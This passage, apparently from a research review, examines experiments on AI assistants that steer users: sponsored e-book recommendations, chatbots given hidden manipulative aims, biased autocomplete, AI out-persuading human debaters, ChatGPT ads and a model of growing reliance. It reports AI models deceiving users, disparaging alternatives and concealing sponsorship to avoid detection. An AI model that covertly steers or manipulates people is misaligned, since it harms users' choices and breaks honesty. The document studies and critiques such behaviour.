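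Persuasion had an influence of about 41 percentage points against the 20% baseline. Of every 100 readers, 80 would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book, and persuasion changed the choice of 41 of them if it discouraged nobody from choosing a sponsored one. The differences between the five models were not statistically significant, but only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the experiment could easily have missed differences of 20 points.

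The instructions for the persuasion version were unusually strong. They told the model to persuade readers by whatever strategies worked, and added that participants had agreed to be deceived. The 61.2% therefore indicates what these models can do when an operator asks them to persuade and gives them a reason to comply, not how often shopping assistants do so today.

### How the models persuaded readers

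The researchers had three AI models classify the techniques in each conversation and counted a technique only when all three agreed. In the persuasion version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than descriptions of other books. The assistants connected sponsored books to the reader's tastes far more often, and they attached caveats and warnings mostly to the other books. They rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue.

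Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. Enthusiastic language about the sponsored book did not predict choices, but the assistants used it in nearly every conversation, so there was little variation to analyse. The researchers didn't assign techniques at random, so a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have encouraged the assistant to describe the others less favourably.

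If auditors checked an assistant's answers for steering by looking only for false claims or exaggerated praise, they would miss a description that was just shorter and duller than the one above it.

The experiment probably leaves out some ways an operator could steer shoppers. The assistant had to show all five books that the catalogue search returned, so it couldn't omit a strong rival to a sponsored book. A commercial assistant can also steer shoppers through the questions it asks and their order, as the economist Martino Banchio argues in an article for Bocconi University. A real sponsor would also aim its books at readers likely to want them, which could both raise sales and reduce the harm to readers.

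### Labels and detection

With a warning before the session and a label on each sponsored book, the rate was 55.5%, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The warning and labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The researchers ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, so they did not randomly assign people to labelled or unlabelled persuasion.

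Even so, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book after learning that the assistant would promote some titles. They had little reason to resist, because all five books closely matched their request and they weren't paying. Knowing an adviser's motive can in theory help a shopper discount the advice, but the labels showed only which books the assistant favoured, not that it was describing the other four less generously. Sometimes the assistant presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

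After the session, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it favoured. They scored each answer by the share of named books that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

| Version | Noticed bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Overall detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
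| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The overall score is roughly the product of the other two columns (for persuasion, 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179). Detection was low mainly because few people noticed anything. People who noticed persuasion could usually name the right books, but those who reported bias on the search page did little better than guessing.

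The score for the labelled version is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. Most people may have overlooked a label that was in front of them for several minutes, or they may have expected some books to be sponsored and so not considered it "bias", the word used in the question. Asking people which books carried a label would have distinguished between these explanations.

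Concealment reduced the influence by a third if measured from zero, or by half if measured from the 20% baseline, and brought the share who noticed bias close to the level for placement. An operator that feared complaints might accept less influence so that fewer people noticed. It would still sell sponsored books to 40.7% of readers, and only 14.6% of them would notice any bias.

### Whether the readers lost anything

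The researchers also collected three kinds of evidence about benefit: ratings, a choice between the book and a dollar, and the same choice repeated after they revealed the sponsorship.

| Version | Experience (1–5) | Confidence that the book fits (1–5) | Kept the book | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 4.16 | 3.84 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
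| Persuasion | 4.16 | 3.79 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 4.03 | 3.78 | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 4.08 | 3.76 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Readers rated all four chat versions above the search page. On a separate index of satisfaction with the session, only chat placement and ordinary persuasion scored significantly higher than search. Neither version made readers more confident that the book suited them or more likely to say they would read it within a month.

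These ratings suggest that people enjoyed choosing a book by conversation, but do not show that they chose better books that way. On average, people rated the persuading assistant the same as the one that only placed sponsored books first, although the persuading assistant had changed far more choices, so an operator that tracked satisfaction would see no difference between the two.

The dollar offer was meant to measure how much participants valued the book by what they chose to do. About two thirds took the money, so most apparently valued a $7.40 book at less than a dollar. The share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between any two versions.

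A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found a difference worth caring about. With 400 people per version and a keep rate of about 35%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 400) = 0.0337, or 3.37 percentage points.

A real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 3.37 = 9.4 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers also corrected for making ten comparisons, which raises this minimum to about 12 points.

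Steering could leave readers with books they value less and lower the keep rate only slightly. Suppose persuasion moved 41% of readers to a book worth 50 cents less to them, and a tenth of those readers had valued their original choice at between $1.00 and $1.50. Only that tenth would switch from preferring the book to preferring the dollar, so the keep rate would fall by about 4 percentage points (0.41 × 10%). The keep rate would not reflect the loss to readers who valued both books at more than a dollar, or both at less.

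Readers in the persuasion version kept their book 7.4 percentage points more often than readers in the chat placement version, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 16.5, so a large fall in the share who kept it is unlikely. Salvi and colleagues take the results as a sign that the assistants created genuine conviction. But persuasion produces conviction whether or not the book is good. Readers made this choice minutes after an assistant had praised the book, before they had read a page of it. As with the glossy products that look good until their flaws appear, their valuation at that moment partly reflects the assistant's influence.

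After readers learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by 1.2 points with search, a drop that was not statistically significant. In the ordinary persuasion version, 26 people switched from the book to the dollar and 5 switched the other way. Most of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book stayed with it.

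Some of those who switched may have realised that the assistant had oversold the book, and others may have disliked being manipulated. The fall was just as large in the labelled version, where people already knew that the assistant promoted some titles. That fits a dislike of manipulation better, though the debriefing also told people more than the labels had. People had not read the book when they decided whether to switch. The researchers never learned what people would have thought after reading it, because logistical problems prevented them from sending any e-books. They paid participants the retail price instead.

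None of the five versions included a neutral assistant that promoted no books. Chat placement came closest, but it still showed the sponsored book first. Its instructions also barred the model from writing its own descriptions, so it gave readers less help than an equally capable neutral assistant could have. The experiment therefore measures influence well, but it doesn't show how much readers lost by being steered.

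### A design that would measure the cost

The worked example of the shop compared average outcomes for people shopping alone, with a neutral assistant and with an assistant that steers them. An experiment could estimate all three averages by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first group would use the catalogue alone. The second would have an assistant instructed to find the book each reader would enjoy most, and the third would have the same model with an added instruction to favour sponsored books.

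Both assistants would search the same catalogue and see the same kind of results, with one book in five carrying a hidden mark. The neutral assistant would have no instruction about the mark, but researchers could still count how often its users chose a marked book. The influence of the added instruction is the difference between that rate and the steering group's rate.

Researchers would then need to measure how well the choices turned out, perhaps two months later. They could record whether people finished the book and ask how much they would have paid for it had they known what they know now. From the three groups' averages, they could calculate the benefit and the cost of steering, as in the shop example. No reader can compare her book with the one she would otherwise have chosen, but random assignment lets researchers make that comparison between groups.

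People who hated their book might ignore the follow-up survey, so steering could look harmless even if it led more people to hate their book. Reading records from the e-book app would help, since they cover everyone who consents at the start. The study would also need about 4,000 people in each group to detect a 3-percentage-point difference in a share of about 35% (2 × 2.8² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.03² ≈ 4,000). That is about ten times as many as in the e-book experiment.

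Measuring preferences before people shop can reduce that number, because researchers can then score every choice against what the person wanted. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) uses this method to study whether consumers gain from being able to choose between algorithms. Participants chose alternatives of higher expected value when they faced the algorithm that served only the user. The method works best when people know what they want. Someone who asks an assistant about vacuum cleaners may not know which features matter until she has talked to it, and the conversation could then be useful partly because it changes her stated preferences.

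### An experiment with a known right answer

Researchers can avoid the wait for an outcome if one option is better for everybody. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a choice between two providers of index funds, which hold a fixed basket of investments. Both funds followed the same invented index, and only their fees differed. An investor who pays in *x* each period gets back

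(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) × growth,

where *β* is a fee on each purchase, *α* is the share the provider takes at the end, and growth depends on the index. Growth is the same for both, so the better provider is the one with the higher value of (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*), however the market moves.

Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while provider B charges 4 per purchase and 1% at the end. Someone who invests 50 each period does better with A, which leaves 49 × 0.96 = 47.04, compared with 46 × 0.99 = 45.54 from B. Someone who invests 200 does better with B, which leaves 196 × 0.99 = 194.04, compared with 199 × 0.96 = 191.04 from A. Each investor therefore has one right answer, even though the choice looks like a matter of taste.

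Some participants chose a provider alone, while others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini that had instructions to promote a randomly selected provider. Compared with those who chose alone, participants chose correctly 23.6 percentage points more often when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points less often when it promoted the worse one.

The same chatbot made people better or worse off depending on which provider it promoted. If investors respond as strongly as they did in each case, they gain on average only when the chatbot promotes the better provider more than 29.3 / (23.6 + 29.3) = 55% of the time. This calculation counts right choices and ignores how much each mistake costs.

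The gap between the two chatbots is 52.9 points, but that probably overstates the harm from steering. Greubel and colleagues told the helpful chatbot which provider to promote, whereas a neutral assistant would have to work out the answer and would sometimes get it wrong. In their experiment, every steered choice was also a mistake, whereas a steered reader in the e-book experiment may have ended up with a book she liked just as much.

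In another version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank. A different participant played the bank and earned a bonus when the investor chose the promoted provider. Greubel and colleagues found that disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. Human advisers with a similar incentive also moved investors toward the promoted provider, but less than the chatbot did. Compared with these advisers, the chatbot raised the share of right choices by 9.9 percentage points more when promoting the better provider and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one.

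### Assistants and spending

The e-book readers didn't have to pay, so their choices can't show whether an assistant leads people to spend more. Zac and Gal (2025) tested this in *The price of advice*, a laboratory experiment with 265 people. Each had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever was left. One group used ordinary online search, a second ChatGPT and a third Gemini. A fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

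People who used an assistant spent more than those who searched. The steering version increased spending the most, by more than one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. Zac and Gal write on the website ProMarket that the products had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups, and conclude that the assistants raised spending without improving value.

The evidence that people spent more is stronger than the evidence that they got nothing for the extra money. An Amazon rating is an average across other buyers, who may have rated a cheap T-shirt highly because it was cheap, and it doesn't measure whether the shopper in the experiment liked the shirt. With about 66 people in each group, the experiment would also often have missed a substantial difference in ratings, as large as half a standard deviation (2.8 × √(2/66) ≈ 0.5).

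ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to raise spending, so the increase in those groups did not come from steering towards a sponsor. Zac and Gal attribute it partly to the products people saw, since Amazon's own search tends to put bestsellers first, while the assistants favoured established brands. They also found slightly warmer language in conversations with the steering version. In one message, it suggested that a shopper looking for a black T-shirt might prefer something that felt more premium. The experiment changed the products and the wording together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

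This is close to the three-group design, with ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini as a rough stand-in for the neutral assistant. But an assistant that leans towards well-known brands isn't neutral, and the experiment didn't measure how people later felt about what they bought.

In this experiment, unlike the e-book one, people who used an assistant reported lower trust and found the task harder than those who searched. An assistant can apparently change what people pay without gaining their trust. The two experiments used different interfaces and products, so the higher ratings for chat in the e-book experiment may not apply to other shops.

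### What people do after a recommendation in ordinary life

All these participants had to choose something, whereas most people who read a recommendation at home can do nothing about it. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed what people did after ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini named a brand. They work for Scrunch AI, a company that measures how AI affects consumers, and used its panel of people who had agreed to share their conversations and browsing.

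The study recorded whether, within a week, a person searched Google for the brand, visited the brand's own site or opened a page for its products at a retailer. It did not observe purchases. Iannelli and Ai compared this behaviour with the same person's behaviour in the weeks beginning two, three and four weeks earlier.

A simple comparison would exaggerate the assistant's influence, because many mentions concern brands that people already use. Someone who asks how to manage a Netflix download was probably going to visit Netflix anyway. On average, visits to the brand's site were already above their earlier level in the three days before a mention. The researchers therefore looked at people with no recorded contact with the brand during the previous week, and at mentions that recommended it.

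| Within a week | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Increase after a passing mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 1.8 points |
| Visited its site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 1.1 points |
| Opened a retailer's page for it | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.3 points |

For every hundred recommendations, about four more people searched for the brand and one more opened a retailer's page. In answers that left out rival brands, searches rose by 4.4 percentage points for the recommended brands and 0.6 for the rivals. A general interest in running watches, for example, should have raised searches for both groups.

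However, the assistants' answers weren't assigned at random, so a person may have searched for a recommended product that she would have searched for anyway. For example, she may have just heard about a particular watch from a friend and described it to the assistant without naming it. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomised experiment could rule this out. They don't disclose the size of the panel, and their employer has a commercial interest in showing that assistants' recommendations matter.

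Some of their other results would be useful to test in such an experiment. The order in which an answer named the brands made no clear difference to later searches, unlike the order of results on Google. Searches rose by 6.6 points after ChatGPT's recommendations and 1.5 points after Gemini's, but the difference was not significant among people who used both assistants. ChatGPT's users seem to be more active on the web in general, so the larger figure doesn't mean ChatGPT is more persuasive.

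These small increases are consistent with the 41 points in the e-book experiment. The e-book readers had to pick one of the books on the screen, and two in five picked a different one because of the assistant. The panel study counts every recommendation, including those that people read and forgot. It doesn't measure how many buyers chose a different brand because of the assistant, or whether that brand suited them. It also doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because it compares people with their own earlier behaviour and not with users of an assistant that doesn't favour particular brands.

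### Advertising in assistants today

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October, they had reached or were about to reach 89 countries, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. Google has carried ads in its AI search summaries since 2024, according to reporting cited in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

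In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to label ads, keep them apart from answers and prevent them from influencing answers. The company chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and her earlier responses to ads. It says that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, and that ads can't appear near topics such as health or politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

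Before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you" (The Hans India, *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*). OpenAI repeated the promise in October for a new format that puts visual ads beside generated images (RTTNews, *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation*, 2026).

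If OpenAI keeps to this, its ads resemble the placement versions of the e-book experiment more than the persuasion versions. That promise matters a good deal to users, because persuasion changed many choices in the experiment and placement only a few. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI matches its ads to the conversation, while the experiment assigned sponsorship at random.

Users can't easily check the promise themselves. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Those measures may not reveal whether ads influence ChatGPT's recommendations, since the e-book readers rated a persuading assistant as highly as one that described every book neutrally. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, and compare the change in how often it recommends that brand with the change for similar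 brands that don't advertise.

Ads may also become harder to distinguish from answers. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. The answers such an agent gives users are themselves advertising, and a promise about ChatGPT's own answers may not cover them.

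## Experiments on beliefs and decisions in conversation

People also ask assistants about politics, savings, health and their private lives, and may not suspect that the assistant favours a particular answer. Researchers often have no purchase to record afterwards, so they measure whether the conversation changed what people believe or decide.

### Manipulative cues and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They separately measured *propensity*, the share of the model's replies that contain at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, and *efficacy*, how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model than in a baseline condition. A model can score high on one measure and low on the other, because people can ignore manipulative cues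 and can be persuaded by ordinary arguments.

Each participant considered a choice in one of three areas. In public policy, they rated a proposal from 0 to 100. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, one stronger and one less likely to cause side effects. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In two versions of the discussion, Gemini was instructed to pursue a hidden aim, such as winning support for the proposal. In one it was also instructed not to deceive anyone, and in the other to use manipulative cues.

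Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could spend part of a small bonus acting on it, by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen mix of funds or paying for a trial of a supplement. Participants believed these were real when they chose, but the researchers had invented them all and told participants so at the end.

The table shows percentages calculated from the paper's counts. The figures for switching sides include only people who began on the side opposite the one the cards or Gemini favoured.

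| | Cards | Gemini, hidden aim | Gemini, hidden aim and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched sides** | | | |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| **Committed money** | | | |
| Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, an AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. But the share of people who switched sides did not differ significantly between the two conditions (49% and 46%).

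Particular cues didn't consistently predict effects either. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. Gemini may have used some cues mainly on people who were already resisting, so these correlations don't show what effect each cue had.

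The measure of propensity is uncertain. The judge labeled 95% of clear examples correctly, but it matched human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. A low rate per reply can add up over a conversation. If 8.8% of replies contained a cue and cues appeared independently, 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one.

Efficacy depends on how persuasive the cards were. In health, the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than those in the other two areas. Health participants also found Gemini less helpful and more repetitive. Both the persuasive cards and an unpersuasive chatbot may therefore have contributed to the weak results in health.

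Finance was the only area where significantly more people committed money after talking to Gemini. They invested in the mix of funds they had settled on, whether or not Gemini had recommended it, so some of the increase may have come from people who simply felt more confident after discussing their choice.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that manipulative agents led people to harmful options at almost the same rate with or without a list of psychological strategies. The trial randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral agent, a manipulative agent with a hidden aim, or a manipulative agent that also had the list. All three used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

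Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to sway people, but their manipulative agent without the list was also told to consider each person's personality and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The trial shows that the list added little to those instructions, but it doesn't show that a hidden aim alone would have worked as well. The policy and finance results for Gemini are better evidence that a hidden aim is enough, because one version had a hidden aim but no instruction to manipulate.

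### What counts as the user's interest

None of the choices that Akbulut and colleagues offered was clearly bad for participants. A risky fund suits some savers, and someone who changes her mind about a policy may be right to do so. The researchers used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm because causing real harm would be unethical. Their results measure influence but can't show how much worse off anyone was.

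Sabour and colleagues instead gave each scenario a best option. In one scenario, an imaginary person wanted a fitness tracker within a budget. One option met the request. The others were a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees. Other participants considered emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend, where the best option was to address the problem constructively. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

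| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial scenarios** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional scenarios** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

This trial comes close to measuring steering as defined here because it includes a neutral agent. In the financial scenarios, the manipulative agent raised the rate of harmful switches by 33 percentage points, from 28.3% with the neutral agent to 61.4%. The paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% and 62.3%, a difference of 26.5 points. On either set of figures, even users of the neutral agent switched to harmful financial options about as often as to the best one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the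 model may be responsible.

Under their instructions, the manipulative agents earned 100 points for the promoted option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A real sponsor has no reason to steer a customer toward some other bad product, so ordinary commercial steering may do less harm than these agents did. Participants also chose for an imaginary person and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been easier to persuade.

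In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) let 1,035 people choose an everyday question, for example about work, money or relationships, to discuss with GPT-4o. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on it, collecting private details or encouraging the user to spend. Others had a helpful one, such as encouraging the user to seek support from other people, protect their data or look for cheaper options. Two versions had no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement related to the aim.

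Chatbots moved users' beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction when their aims were harmful, but not detectably when their aims were helpful. Giving the chatbot a profile of the user made little difference in either case. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with many of the helpful statements or were neutral about them, which left less room for change. If so, the results don't show that chatbots are better at misleading people than at helping them.

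The researchers judged whether an aim was harmful by its type. This works well for collecting needless private information, but encouraging someone to work longer hours is less clearly harmful, because they may want a promotion more than free time. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that influence can benefit society and still be paternalistic towards the person.

| | What counts as the user's interest | Baseline |
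|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Not defined, since either choice might suit her | One-sided cards |
| Sabour and colleagues | The option that best fits an imaginary person's needs | A neutral agent |
| Shen and colleagues | Depends on the type of hidden aim | A chatbot with no hidden aim |

These differences make it hard to compare the sizes of the effects.

Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict how far each person's beliefs would move. The predictions correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5 and systematically underestimated their size. Tests in which a model plays the user could therefore make a manipulative assistant look less effective than it is.

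### Writing help that shifts opinions

An assistant can also change a person's opinion while helping her with something else. Autocomplete tools, for example, can save a writer effort whatever opinion the suggested words express. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing in schools. Those who used an autocomplete tool biased towards one position expressed attitudes closer to that position in a survey afterwards.

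Biased autocomplete shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. An earlier experiment by Jakesch had found a similar pattern among more than 1,500 people writing about whether social media is good for society. People with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023).

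Biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to users effectively writing the biased views themselves, since writing something can change what a person thinks. But Particle.news reports that opinions also changed when people didn't accept the suggestions. Perhaps reading and rejecting a suggestion still affected which arguments they considered.

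The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, and participants didn't realise their opinions had changed, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. In the e-book experiment, too, a warning and labels had no clear effect. A writer can learn from a warning which way the tool leans, but she still doesn't know what she would have thought without it, so she can't tell how far to correct her view.

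A biased AI writing tool can leave a user better off by helping her finish an essay faster, even if it also changes her opinion. An unbiased version could have saved her as much time, so the benefit doesn't have to come with the influence.

### AI and expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations whose whole purpose was persuasion, whereas the autocomplete experiments studied a biased tool that people used for something else. Participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

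| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations, but didn't significantly improve their results.

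The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims generally changed opinions more.

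The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching led debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of only about 4.6. They still persuaded people as well as the slower AI, which made 12 claims.

People couldn't reliably tell which claims were true. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

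Persuasive AI could still leave people better informed, because it gives them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this depends on how accurate the AI is and what its conversations replace. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so even an imperfect AI could improve on what people would otherwise have heard.

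The number of true claims an AI makes can't settle whether a user is better informed, because that also depends on what she would have read instead. Suppose an AI makes 33 true claims and four false ones in favour of a policy. If the conversation replaces a campaign leaflet that makes three true claims and three false ones, she will probably be better informed. If it replaces an article that makes ten true claims on each side, she reads more true claims, but she also reads four false ones that she can't identify and misses the case against the policy.

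Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to the technology. A company could tilt a debate by choosing which positions its model will argue for. A campaign that uses the model would then depend on the company much as the user depends on her assistant's provider.

### Advice and later well-being

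*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run mainly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In it, 2,302 British residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The chatbot had no hidden aim, so the trial studied influence without deliberate steering.

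Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies. Giving the chatbot information about the person raised the rate for personal advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. People were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences than other advice.

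These figures don't show that people accept whatever an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI justified badly. The chatbot in the British trial usually gave sensible advice, so people may often have had good reason to follow it.

The figures don't measure influence as defined here either. Someone may already have planned to talk to her manager before the chatbot advised it. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and they may have misremembered or exaggerated it. The 16-point gap with the control group doesn't solve this, because people may find it easier or harder to act on advice about hobbies. A better test would randomly vary which of two reasonable suggestions the chatbot makes and compare what people do.

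Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related subjects into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the control group. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so a lasting gain of 0.09 is unlikely.

People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but this was also true of advice about hobbies. Those who were ready to make changes in their lives might both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

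The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests any lasting benefit was small. A broad score could still miss specific gains, such as a better approach to a job interview.

The finding of no lasting harm also has limits. The researchers' software checked every reply and replaced those it flagged as harmful. Without it, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Each participant had only one conversation, so the trial can't show what happens to people who ask for advice every day.

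### Attitudes, costly choices and later outcomes

Attitude ratings can detect small changes immediately, but people give up nothing by changing a rating, and the change may not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect suggests that it changed some minds and didn't just lead people to give the answer they thought researchers wanted. The decline also shows that a rating taken minutes after a conversation is a poor predictor of what people will believe months later.

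A choice that costs money is better evidence than a stated belief of whether people will act on what they say, and the two measures can give different results. In the policy experiments with Gemini, the share of people who switched sides was 14 to 18 percentage points higher than with the cards, but the share who donated was less than 3 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants in India were more likely than those in the other countries to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

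An AI can also greatly affect how people spend money. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI changed what people did, but the experiment doesn't show that it left them worse off. Someone who gives away part of her bonus has less money, but she may be glad she gave it.

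Researchers need to measure later outcomes to learn whether people are glad of what they did, and they need a suitable comparison to learn whether the assistant was responsible. The British advice trial measured well-being weeks later but had no assistant that steered people. Sabour and colleagues compared neutral and manipulative agents, but participants' choices had only imaginary consequences. Combining the two designs would be ethically difficult because researchers would have to steer people towards real choices that might harm them. They could limit the harm by using choices with small consequences, as in the three-group design for e-books.

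Influence that fades can still have lasting consequences if people act on it before it fades. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give, but people had already made the first donations. Similarly, an assistant may talk someone into a two-year phone contract, and she may change her mind within a week but still have to pay for two years.

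## Reliance that grows with use, and why approval ratings miss it

Most experiments with AI assistants cover a single conversation, so they can't show how advice affects someone who asks for it every day. A driver with a new navigation app might check its first few routes against a map. The routes are usually good, so she stops checking. After a year, she can't find her way without the app. She still wants to go to the same places, and no single route harmed her.

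Oberman's (2026) *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses an example like this to introduce a mathematical model of an adviser that can only send messages. Such an adviser seems safe because people can ignore it. The model shows what can happen when the adviser's messages change how often people ignore it.

### How reliance grows

*Reliance* is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the system's advice, which Oberman writes as *ε*. In each round, the adviser sends one message. The person follows it with probability *ε* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The probability of any outcome is therefore

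(1 − *ε*) × its probability if she acts on her own + *ε* × its probability if she follows the advice.

If her reliance is 0.3 and the app recommends the coast road when she would have taken the motorway, she takes the coast road 30% of the time.

Each message also changes her reliance in the next round:

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*).

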